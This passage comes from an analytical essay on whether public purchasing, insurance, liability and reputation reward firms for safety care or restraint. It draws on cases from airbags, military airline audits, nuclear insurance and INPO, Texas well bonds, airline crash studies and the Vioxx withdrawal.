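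Demand continued to lead carmakers to install airbags before the law required them. Congress required airbags for both front seats in all cars from the 1998 model year, but NHTSA expected nearly every 1996 model to have them. Even so, the industry people whom Abeles and colleagues interviewed all ranked regulation as the main cause of airbag adoption and demand second.

Abeles and colleagues credit the federal order with helping to jump-start Ford's commercial airbag programme. The evidence fits this claim better than Nader's broader prediction that the purchase would revive the momentum behind airbags generally. The order probably explains why Ford was the first American company to bring airbags back, perhaps a year or two before the 1984 rule would have given it a reason to. The rule, falling costs and Chrysler's marketing contributed more to the later surge in airbags.

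### Airlines that carry soldiers

A crash that killed American soldiers led to a stricter purchasing rule in aviation. On 12 December 1985, a chartered Arrow Air DC-8 crashed after taking off from Gander, Newfoundland, killing all 256 people on board, including 248 American soldiers returning from peacekeeping duty in Egypt. Five of the nine members of the Canadian investigation board thought ice on the wings was the most likely cause, and the other four dissented.

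Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1987, which bars the Defense Department from chartering an airline to carry troops unless the airline meets federal safety standards, has at least 12 months' experience of similar flying and passes a technical safety evaluation. Arrow Air had held a valid federal licence, so the act set stricter requirements than the law did for airlines carrying the public.

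The department's inspectors visit an airline's offices and hangars about every two years. They examine its maintenance records, crew training, management and finances, inspect a sample of its aircraft, and watch crews at work from the cockpit. Between visits, analysts review the airline's performance. A Commercial Airlift Review Board decides whether to approve, suspend or reinstate each airline. A suspended airline immediately loses its military business but can still sell tickets to other customers.

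The best-known case of the inspectors finding trouble early is ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline. The department turned down its application in 1995 over safety concerns. In May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Federal investigators partly blamed the airline's poor oversight of its maintenance contractor. The department had kept troops off ValuJet's aircraft, but losing that business did not stop the airline from flying civilians.

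Approval has not guaranteed safety either. In November 2004, a small aircraft working under a Defense Department contract flew into a mountain in Afghanistan, killing three soldiers and three crew members. American investigators listed the lack of oversight in Afghanistan by both the department and the civil aviation regulator among the contributing causes.

Two crashes are too few to show whether approved airlines are safer, and accident rates are little help because fatal accidents are so rare. If approved airlines flew 30,000 military charters without a fatal accident, the usual statistical test would only rule out a rate above about one in 10,000 flights, and ordinary airline travel is already far safer than that. Well-managed airlines are also more likely to seek approval, so a better safety record wouldn't show that approval made them safer.

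### The audit that airlines require of each other

Airlines also buy from one another. In a code-share, one airline sells seats under its own name on flights a partner operates, so a partner's crash can damage both businesses. In April 1999 Delta suspended its code-share with Korean Air after a Korean Air cargo plane crashed in Shanghai, the latest in a series of fatal accidents. Korean Air could still fly to the United States, but it lost the passengers Delta had been sending it.

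Airlines used to inspect their partners separately, so an airline with ten partners might face ten similar audits. In 2003 the industry's trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), introduced a shared audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Its auditors check an airline against hundreds of standards for flying, maintenance, cargo and ground handling. The airline must correct any failures before it joins a public register, and must normally repeat the audit every two years. Many airlines now expect their code-share partners to be on the register, and IATA requires its members to be on it.

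IATA has generally reported fewer accidents per flight among registered airlines than among others. Much of that gap could come from selection, because registered airlines tend to be larger and to have newer aircraft and stricter national regulators.

Selection alone could make registered airlines look much safer than unregistered ones. For example, well-run airlines might have one accident per million flights and badly run ones three, whether or not they are audited. If well-run airlines made 80% of the registered flights and 20% of the unregistered ones, the registered group would have 1.4 accidents per million flights and the unregistered group 2.6. Comparing the same airlines before and after they joined, with later joiners as a control group, would give a better estimate of the audit's effect.

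Selection bias matters less to an airline choosing a partner than to a researcher. If the airlines on the register are safer, it helps the airline choose, even if the audit made none of them safer. But a regulator who wants to know whether the requirement prevents accidents needs an estimate of its causal effect.

### Where buying power runs out

A buyer's influence depends on its share of the market. Ford sold about 1.3 million cars in the United States in 1982, so an order for 5,000 was less than 0.4% of a year's sales. GM could refuse to bid with little effect on its sales. The Defense Department has more influence over charter airlines that depend on military work than it had over ValuJet, which filled its aircraft with holidaymakers.

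Budgets limit what a public buyer can demand. NHTSA treated the Tempo airbags as research and development, which let it pay a premium that an ordinary car-buying budget might not have allowed. GSA had run into this problem in the late 1960s, when the law capped the wholesale price of a government saloon at $1,500. The agency told a Senate hearing on the cost of safety equipment that it was short of bids, and Walberg (1968) reported that it was considering smaller cars instead. A company that invests in a safety feature for a public buyer therefore takes the risk that the next budget won't cover it.

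The conditions in these cases also rewarded care much more than restraint. Ford earned its order by adding an airbag to 5,000 cars, and it could still sell well over a million others without one. An airline that grounds an aircraft over a doubtful engine may protect its place on an approved list, but it doesn't get paid for the cancelled flight. Buyers usually need the product, so a supplier that holds it back has failed to deliver.

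A buyer can reward a delay by committing to a purchase early and accepting delivery late. If the buyer keeps the order open during the delay, the firm doesn't lose that sale to a faster rival. GSA came close to this when it planned in about 1982 to buy 1985 models and then waited for Ford to build them. GSA could wait because it could keep buying ordinary cars in the meantime. A buyer doesn't have that option when the delayed product has no substitute.

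## What insurers have done to reward care

An insurer collects its premium in advance, so it saves money whenever the insured firm avoids an accident, whether by using better equipment or by doing less of the dangerous work. A fleet buyer, by contrast, needs the cars and gains nothing when a supplier makes fewer of them.

### How an insurer can change what a firm does

A company that stores fuel might have a 4% chance each year of a leak costing $5 million. Sensors costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance, saving an expected $100,000 a year. The company would buy them if it were uninsured, but if its policy covered every leak for a fixed premium, it would have no financial reason to, which is a simple case of moral hazard.

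An insurer can restore the incentive by charging safer companies less. It expects to pay $200,000 a year in claims for a company without sensors and $100,000 for one with them. If it passes on the difference, the company spends $60,000 on sensors and saves $100,000 on premiums. Insurers set such prices using application forms, site surveys and records of past claims, according to a research summary by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, published by the Cato Institute.

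A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. It rewards care even when the insurer can't see what precautions a firm takes, but the effect may be weak. With a $1 million deductible, the sensors would save the fuel company an expected $20,000, a third of their cost. They would pay for themselves only if the deductible were at least $3 million, and the company would then be carrying most of the risk itself.

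Insurers can also inspect the firms they cover. Those that cover landfills against pollution claims send engineers to see how the operator built the site and disposes of waste, and to recommend changes. An insurer can make a precaution a condition of cover, and refuse to pay a claim if the firm lied about it. As a last resort, it can refuse to insure the firm. Refusal stops a firm from going ahead only if a law, a lender or a customer requires it to have insurance, or if its managers won't take the risk without it.

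Some prevention is worthwhile for insurers only if they fund it together. American home insurers pay for a research facility that tests houses against artificial hurricanes and hail, much as car insurers pay for crash tests. Insurers also wrote many of the standards that later became fire codes, and they lobby for stricter laws.

A premium is also a charge on the activity itself. If the fuel company opens a second depot a year late, it saves that year's premium of $200,000. This small reward for restraint covers the lost profit only if the depot was barely worth opening. If the depot would have sensors, the company saves only $100,000 by waiting, so a discount for care reduces the reward for delay.

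### The dispute over regulation by insurance

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can often control risky conduct better than governments can. Unlike regulators, insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, because they pay the claims. They can also offer a lower premium for each precaution and let firms choose the ones that save more than they cost, whereas regulators usually impose one standard on everyone.

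Ben-Shahar and Logue draw some of their best evidence from workers' compensation, the American system in which employers insure against injuries at work regardless of fault. Insurers base each employer's premium on its claims record, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, reply that insurers mostly offset carelessness that insurance itself causes. A firm takes less care once it is insured. Inspections or deductibles restore some of that care, but the firm may still be no safer than it would have been without a policy. They also doubt that competing insurers have much reason to invest in prevention. If an insurer paid for the fuel company's sensors, a rival could win the customer a year later by offering a lower premium, because the sensors would already be in place.

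Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. They argue that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents while their policies run, but that the industry as a whole would have little to sell in a world without risk.

Trout offers a way to settle the dispute one industry at a time, by asking two questions. The first is what makes firms careless before they buy insurance, such as too few assets to pay for an accident, a race for market share, or overconfident managers. If nothing does, insurers have nothing to correct. The second is whether the insurers' efforts to reduce harm would outweigh the moral hazard they bring. If cover makes firms careless enough to add $2 million a year to expected harm, for example, inspections must remove more than $2 million a year for insurance to reduce harm overall.

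The first step usually points to accidents that hurt third parties, who can't punish a careless firm by taking their business elsewhere. Liability is then the main pressure on the firm, and when something weakens it, an insurer might supply the missing pressure. An insurer can add little when the victims are customers who can judge a product's safety. Some accidents hurt both groups, as when an airliner crash kills passengers and people on the ground.

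The second step depends partly on the insurer. Trout finds that the best-known successes nearly all involve mutual insurers, whose policyholders own the company and so profit directly from one another's care. Specialist insurers also do well. So do monopoly insurers, because no rival can take the customers they have made safer. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

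Insurers fail worst at rewarding care when avoiding lawsuits is cheaper than avoiding harm. Those that cover employers against discrimination claims, for example, have concentrated on coaching employers to avoid being sued. Negligence law makes this worse, because courts judge a firm largely by its industry's usual practice. An insurer that covers a whole industry will want every firm to meet that standard, but may not want the standard to rise.

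Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI products, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The company did not fund the research. The framework is qualitative and includes no estimate of how often insurers reduce harm overall.

### Car insurance discounts

American car insurers have long cut premiums for protective equipment. Ben-Shahar and Logue report discounts, often of 20%, for LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It also deters theft of other people's cars, so an insurer with many customers gains from protection that no single owner would pay for in full.

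The discount goes to the driver, however, so a carmaker benefits only if the discount lets it sell more cars or charge more for the equipment. In the 1970s and 1980s, some insurers took about 30% off the part of the premium that covered occupants' medical bills if the car had an airbag. If that part cost $60 a year, the discount was worth $180 over ten years, while Ford was charging as much as $815 for an airbag on its Tempo. A saving of that size could not have persuaded many buyers to pay for an airbag, and little of it could have reached Ford.

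Insurers put more pressure on carmakers through the courts. State Farm, the largest American car insurer, led the challenge that overturned the repeal of the automatic-protection rule. The insurers wanted a mandate for every manufacturer, and such a mandate gave no special reward to the most cautious one.

The better evidence on pricing comes from car insurance. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.

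Liability insurers also have a reason to charge more for heavy vehicles, because they pay for the damage these vehicles do to others. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that higher premiums should push buyers towards lighter cars. That would partly offset the bias of crash ratings towards protecting a car's own occupants, but the argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate the size of the effect.

### Conditions in aircraft policies

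Aviation insurers require much more of pilots than the law does. US law requires the owner of a single-engine turboprop to pass a flight review every two years. Insurers commonly require a course on that model before the owner flies it alone, and more training every year. They also set a minimum number of flying hours, and a pilot who falls short may have to fly with an instructor for the first 25 or 50 hours.

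This is one of the few insurance conditions that make someone wait. But it applies to the pilot, and the manufacturer can deliver the aircraft in the meantime. A pilot who dislikes the terms may be able to fly without insurance, because American federal law doesn't require it for private flying, though a lender that has financed the aircraft usually will.

The effect on accidents is hard to measure. Public accident records list a pilot's experience but usually not the terms of the owner's insurance policy, and cautious pilots may seek out training even when insurers don't require it. Some indirect evidence suggests that training pilots on a particular aircraft model reduces accidents. In 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration required every pilot of the Mitsubishi MU-2, a fast twin-engined turboprop with a poor safety record, to take a standard course, and fatal crashes became much rarer.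 But because the requirement came from a regulator, the case doesn't show what insurers can achieve alone.

Insurers can also exclude a danger from cover until the customer deals with it. Before 2000, aviation insurers excluded losses from computers misreading the new year's date, and restored cover to airlines that showed they had checked their systems. Trout credits insurers with prompting repairs. Few systems failed, even in organisations that had prepared little, so it is unclear how many accidents the condition prevented.

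### Refusal and the 1976 swine flu vaccine

In February 1976 a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Four drug companies began making the vaccine. By the end of June their insurers had declined to cover claims from the programme, and the companies would not release the vaccine without protection against those claims.

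The insurers had no evidence that the vaccine was dangerous. They expected that, among tens of millions of vaccinated people, many would fall ill by coincidence and sue. Defending against so many claims, even groundless ones, could have been ruinous.

Congress hesitated until early August, when an unexplained outbreak of pneumonia at a veterans' convention in Philadelphia revived fears of an epidemic. Doctors later identified it as a separate illness, Legionnaires' disease. On 12 August Ford signed a law that made people with claims sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The government could still recover its costs from a company that had been negligent.

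Vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials halted vaccination because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at about one case in 100,000 vaccinations. The epidemic never arrived. The government faced more than 4,000 claims and paid roughly $90 million.

The insurers' refusal delayed the vaccine for about six weeks, which makes it a stronger restraint than any discount. But the companies could not regain coverage by running another safety trial, because the insurers were worried about the number of lawsuits rather than a particular fault. Congress ended the delay because it wanted the vaccine, without learning anything new about its safety. By holding out, the manufacturers gained legal protection for going ahead.

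Governments also stepped in for airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within a week, insurers gave notice that they would cut each airline's cover to $50 million for war and terrorism damage to people and property on the ground. American and European governments provided the missing cover so that airlines could keep flying. Refusal of cover is therefore least likely to last when a government considers the product essential.

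### Nuclear power and the liability cap

Private insurers also hesitated to insure nuclear reactors in the 1950s, and electricity companies were reluctant to build them without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), the law was meant to ensure that accident victims were compensated and to remove an obstacle to private investment.

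The Price-Anderson Act limited what the nuclear industry could owe for an accident. Insurers pooled $60 million of cover per reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with contributions from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the act for 40 years. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge, for a total of roughly $16 billion.

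The operators owe nothing beyond that sum, although Congress could decide to compensate victims. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than ten trillion yen in compensation since the 2011 accident, several times the American limit. The Cato Institute (2002) called Price-Anderson an implicit subsidy. In the waiting condition, the cap reduces the loss a company avoids by keeping a possibly unsafe reactor shut.

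American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium according to a safety score. In the 1980s the score could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. The average premium was then about $800,000 a year, so a plant with the best score would pay about $400,000 a year less than one with the worst. A large reactor producing 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, sold at $30 each, would earn that much in about 13 hours. The discount could help pay for a repair, but it would not cover the revenue lost in a week's precautionary shutdown.

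The insurers did seem to understand the risk. Trout cites a 1981 analysis by Chernick and colleagues, which inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident once in about 400 years of a single reactor's operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a retrospective study in 1992 found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Even so, the insurers' pricing and inspections had not prevented the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

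### Peer review after Three Mile Island

The accident convinced plant owners that one careless company could ruin them all. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives. The threat was credible because other fuels can generate electricity, so the public could do without nuclear power (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

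In 1979 nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it inspects and grades each plant using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. INPO shares the grades with the other companies' chief executives, so a company with a weak grade has to explain it to its peers. Trout recounts that INPO once helped to force out a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

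A year later, plant owners founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover the cost of replacement electricity after an accident. It now also covers damage to the plants. NEIL sells only to members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections in deciding whom to insure and at what price. A poor inspection therefore costs an owner money and embarrasses it, and an owner that left INPO would lose its NEIL coverage. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes nuclear insurance as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies.

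Trout takes this history as a sign that mutual insurers control risk better than ordinary ones, but the insurers being compared also differ in what they cover. NEIL covers its members' own losses, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public, and owners have more reason to protect their own plants. Some of them had owned a mutual for property damage since 1973, six years before the accident, but had not created anything like INPO in that time.

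Shared liability was also not enough to make reactor owners police each other. Since 1975 the law had required them to contribute to the cost of one another's accidents, but only after an accident had happened. They began to police each other seriously only after the Three Mile Island accident, when they saw what such an accident could do to the industry.

### What improved at nuclear plants, and why

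Plant performance has improved. American reactors produced less than 50% of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, according to Taylor and Wolak. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. No American power reactor has had another meltdown.

A plant that seldom breaks down is probably well maintained, but higher output does not necessarily mean lower risk. The larger problem is that every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there is no group of similar plants outside it for comparison. Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the improvement, but they also point out that regulators controlled the price of nuclear electricity, which limited what an owner could gain by taking risks. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience.

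Competition may have raised output too. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked the sale of plants to companies that competed in open electricity markets with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly from shorter shutdowns. Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety suffered at such plants in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). An owner paid by the megawatt-hour loses a lot of money when a reactor stops unexpectedly, so it has a reason to prevent breakdowns even without an insurer.

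Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, objects that INPO serves the big plant owners, not the insurers. He argues that because it has no competitors, it has become bloated and doesn't try to balance safety against cost. He estimates that a plant pays about as much in INPO dues as it does for liability insurance. If he is right about who controls INPO, it is better evidence that frightened owners will police themselves than that insurers can regulate them.

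The system has done less to make companies stop. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year, so that its owner, FirstEnergy, could check for cracks. FirstEnergy negotiated permission to run it until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. FirstEnergy belonged to INPO, but it still had a strong financial reason to keep the plant running. NEIL's cover for lost output pays when accidental damage stops a reactor, so a manager who shuts one down as a precaution can't count on a payment.

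### Where compulsory cover reduced harm

The clearest measurements come from industries with thousands of small firms. Owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States must show that they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states covered them through a public fund that charged owners about the same regardless of their tanks' age. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the mid-1990s and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for leak-prone tanks.

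In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared leaks there with leaks in a state that kept its fund. Private insurance cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years, because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks. Since the study compared two kinds of cover, it shows the value of pricing by risk but doesn't show that insured owners are safer than uninsured ones.

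Judson Boomhower (2019) came closer to testing that question in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, a study of oil and gas producers in Texas. A producer must plug its wells when they run dry, but a small company could go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. Until the early 2000s, a producer with a good record could pay Texas a small annual fee instead of posting a bond. The state then began to require a bond from every producer. A bond usually comes from an insurer, which pays the state if the producer fails to clean up and then tries to recover the money from the producer. The insurer therefore has reason to turn away companies that look likely to fail.

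The standard bond was $25,000 for a company with up to ten wells, $50,000 for one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more. Companies had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, and they renewed in different months. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already needed a bond with those that did not yet, and separate the rule's effect from changes in the oil price.

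About 6% of producers left the market almost immediately. They were mostly small, and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% were unaffected. Companies abandoned far fewer wells, and violations of the rules that protect groundwater fell. Larger companies with better records took over most of the departing firms' wells.

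The Texas bond requirement is rare evidence that compulsory cover can make firms do less of a risky activity, as well as do it more carefully. It worked even though the bonds were small. A company with ten wells posted only $2,500 for each, usually less than the cost of plugging one. But the risk was easy for insurers to judge, because unplugged wells are common, the cost of plugging them is predictable, and an insurer can learn a good deal from a company's accounts. A nuclear insurer has far fewer accidents to learn from, and its largest possible claim is thousands of times bigger than a Texas bond.

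## Liability, legal protection and loss of reputation

Liability insurers reward care because courts can order the firms they insure to pay for harm. The law also gives firms a direct reason to take care, since a firm that causes fewer accidents owes less in damages. A firm can also lose customers after an accident.

### How the law can favour a cautious firm

Suppose two firms sell heaters, and a $10 thermostat cuts the expected fire damage from $30 a heater to $5. Under strict liability, where care is no defence, the firm that fits thermostats spends $15 a heater on the thermostat and damages, and the firm that doesn't spends $30 on damages. Under negligence, if courts regard the thermostat as due care, the first firm owes no damages and spends only $10, while the second still spends $30.

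The careful firm can keep the difference as profit, or cut its price and take the rival's customers. But it loses this advantage once the rival fits thermostats too, although the threat of damages still deters both firms from removing them. Liability can therefore deter carelessness very well without rewarding careful firms. Only a gain beyond the avoided damages, such as customers won from a disgraced rival, adds to r in the waiting condition.

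Both rules reward a firm less for waiting. If it keeps the safer heater off the market, it saves $5 in expected damages per unsold heater under strict liability and nothing under negligence, but it would presumably earn more than $5 by selling each one.

The law can also favour a firm by shielding it from lawsuits. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and federal law overrides it where the two conflict (pre-emption). A firm that has met a federal standard can sometimes use pre-emption to defeat a lawsuit, which protects a careful firm from a jury that judges its design with hindsight.

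### The carmaker that had not fitted airbags

The Supreme Court applied pre-emption to airbags in *Geier v. American Honda*, decided five to four in May 2000. A woman in the District of Columbia had suffered serious head injuries in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree, and she argued that the car was defective because it had no driver's airbag. Federal rules had not required one, and the ruling protected other carmakers that had left airbags out before they became compulsory, as Insurance Journal reported.

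The majority reasoned that the government had written the 1984 rule on automatic protection to have carmakers phase in several kinds of device gradually, and that a state-law duty to fit airbags immediately would have defeated that plan. The dissenters pointed out that Congress had expressly said that meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability. In 2011 the Court read *Geier* narrowly and allowed a suit against Mazda over a lap belt, because the government had not been trying to preserve carmakers' choice of belts.

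*Geier* removed a possible reward for firms that had been more cautious than the law required. If Honda had lost, carmakers that had left out airbags would have faced claims that Mercedes-Benz, an early adopter, would largely have escaped. Ford would have gained much less, because it had fitted airbags to only a small fraction of its cars.

Legal protection of this kind can also weaken restraint. A firm that is immune whenever it sells lawfully has low expected liability whether or not it waits, so it has less reason to delay. Legal protection rewards waiting only if the firm would lose it by selling sooner.

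### What a crash costs an airline

Economists usually use event studies to measure how an accident affects a firm. An event study estimates how news changed a firm's value by taking the change in its share price and subtracting the change expected from market movements. If an airline's shares normally move in line with the market but fall 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, economists attribute the other 2 percentage points to the news.

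Airlines insure their aircraft and their liability to passengers, so when an airline has a crash, the fall in its share price mostly reflects costs that investors expect later, such as higher premiums and lost customers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) covers 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline lost an average of 1.3% of its share value on the first trading day after the accident. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of this research, puts the loss at about $12 million in 1990 prices.

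Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) separated crashes by fault. After 34 crashes caused by pilot error, the airline lost about 1.6% of its market value in one day and 2.3% in two, or $22 million to $31 million. After 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault, the estimated loss was about half as large. They concluded that investors do not penalise blameless airlines. Rose is more cautious, because the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equal loss in both groups.

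Mitchell and Maloney also found that in the five years after an at-fault crash, an airline paid extra liability premiums totalling about 90% of its annual premium before the crash. Including higher premiums for insuring the aircraft themselves, the increase was worth about $10 million, between a third and a half of the fall in share value. The remaining loss of roughly $12 million to $21 million could reflect lost reputation.

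These sums are small compared with the harm. If a crash kills 50 people and each life is valued at $2 million, the deaths alone are a loss of $100 million. Insurers pay much of the compensation, and Borenstein and Zimmerman describe the loss to shareholders as quite small relative to the total social cost.

Passengers seem to forget crashes quickly. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no fall in demand after crashes between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes. In 13 later accidents, the airline lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but that result was barely statistically significant. That loss would mean over $100 million in lost revenue per accident, far more than the fall in share values, so either the traffic estimate or the share value estimate is probably misleading.

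Reputation may still restrain airlines even if the reaction to a crash is small. Passengers know that even a good airline has some risk of a crash, so they may learn little from one accident. Rose points out that the penalty for neglecting safety could be so severe that no airline dares to do it, in which case the penalty would never appear in event studies.

Rose's own data on 35 airlines provide some evidence against that reassuring possibility. Airlines with higher profits had fewer accidents the following year. An operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and at least 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines. This fits the worry that an airline short of money will save on maintenance now and risk a crash later, when it may be bankrupt anyway.

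### Whether safer rivals gain

A safe airline would profit from a rival's crash if frightened passengers switched to it. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* explains why airlines seldom compete on safety. In theory, two airlines should prefer to offer different levels of safety, because the safer one could charge more and both would avoid a price war. In practice, passengers can recognise a notoriously unsafe airline but can't tell which of the others are safer. Crashes are too rare to reveal much, and outsiders struggle to compare pilot errors and engine failures. Airlines also avoid advertising their safety, partly because it reminds customers that aircraft crash.

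After a crash, some passengers switch airlines and others stop flying. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that the eight deadliest accidents in their later period may have raised demand for other airlines by 1% for a month, but didn't affect those airlines' share prices. In Taiwan, according to Savage, airlines lost about 22% of their monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash, and their rivals also lost about 5%.

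*The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) compared airlines that shared many routes with the crashed carrier and airlines that shared few. It found evidence that passengers switched to rivals and that crashes harmed the whole industry. Which effect is stronger may depend on the death toll. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' share prices rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. Firms that avoid accidents may therefore benefit least when a rival has the kind of accident that most needs preventing.

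Aircraft manufacturers sell to airlines, which know far more about safety than passengers do. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about $100 million, or 10% of its share value, within four days, and another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the DC-10 fleet. The shares partly recovered when evidence pointed to faulty maintenance. McDonnell Douglas's shares barely moved after another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989. Rose suspects that investors in 1979 were reacting more to the regulator than to a loss of reputation. Airlines that flew no DC-10s saw no change in their share prices.

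*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) found clearer gains for rivals. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, and other Boeing aircraft had a series of non-fatal incidents in the following months. The study examined eight dates in the first half of that year. Over the three trading days around each, Boeing's shares fell by an average of 3.7% relative to the market, while Airbus's rose 2.1% and those of Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer, rose 2.5%.

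The figures need some discounting. Three of the dates fell within three trading days in March, so the averages count some of the same price movements more than once. Embraer's largest gain, 7.4%, came in a window that included American Airlines' announcement of an order for 90 Embraer jets. Without that window, its average gain is 1.8%. The gains still suggest that a manufacturer can profit when one of its few competitors is in trouble. But the study did not compare the companies' safety practices, so it can't show that investors were rewarding Airbus for being careful.

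### Vioxx

In 1999, Merck launched Vioxx, one of a new class of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. These drugs relieved pain no better than older anti-inflammatory drugs but caused fewer stomach problems. A trial reported in 2000 found more heart attacks among people who took Vioxx than among people who took naproxen, an older drug. Scientists at first thought this was because naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after new results confirmed the danger.

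When Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, it could lawfully have kept selling the drug, so the withdrawal was restraint, though it came four years after the first warning. Merck's shares lost more than a quarter of their value that day, and tens of thousands of people sued. To protect firms that correct a danger, federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety measure as proof that the original product was defective. But a withdrawal still alerts patients and lawyers to the danger. Liability can therefore give a firm already selling a harmful product a reason to keep quiet about the harm.

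Merck lost the first Vioxx trial, with a $253 million verdict, and analysts predicted liabilities of up to $50 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Vioxx Lawsuits for $4.85 Billion Without Admitting Fault* (2007). Merck fought each case separately and won 12 of the first 17 trials. In November 2007, the company announced it would pay $4.85 billion to settle the American claims over heart attacks and strokes (Merck, 2007). The fund could cover as many as 26,500 cases, an average of about $183,000 each, based on figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck’s Vioxx tactic pays off*. California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits* reported that the settlement equalled about nine months of Merck's profits, and the shares rose 2% on the news.

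A rough calculation suggests that liability gave Merck only a weak incentive to withdraw Vioxx earlier. The drug brought in about $2.5 billion a year, so withdrawing it three years sooner would have cost Merck some $7.5 billion in sales. The settlement, more than $1 billion in legal fees and a $950 million payment to the government in 2011 over its marketing come to about $7 billion, and an earlier withdrawal would have avoided only part of that. The calculation overstates the loss from withdrawing, because it counts revenue rather than profit, and it ignores the damage to Merck's reputation. Even so, a manager in 2001 who thought there was an even chance that the danger was real could have expected to gain by keeping the drug on the market.

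The market did not clearly reward more careful competitors either. *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes* (Collins, Simon and Tennyson, 2013) tracked prescriptions under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, adjusting for existing trends and differences between states.

| Drug or class | Change in prescriptions after the Vioxx withdrawal |
|---|---|
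| Bextra (Pfizer, COX-2 inhibitor) | −52% |
| Celebrex (Pfizer, COX-2 inhibitor) | +16% |
| All COX-2 inhibitors | −27% |
| Older anti-inflammatory drugs | +9% |
| Other painkillers | +16% |

Pfizer thus lost sales of one drug and gained sales of another. In April 2005 it withdrew Bextra at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also required the strictest type of warning on Celebrex. Celebrex then lost all the prescriptions it had gained. The older drugs did benefit, but many were cheap generics whose makers had done nothing especially cautious and simply sold something patients trusted more.

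Evidence from other withdrawals is mixed. Cawley and Rizzo (2005) found that rival drugs gained overall after the diet-drug combination fen-phen was withdrawn, although more of their existing users stopped taking them. Collins and colleagues report that the same economists examined seven withdrawals and found that most reduced the use of other drugs in the class. A rival seems more likely to gain if patients believe the fault was specific to the withdrawn drug.

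### Small aircraft and the 18-year limit

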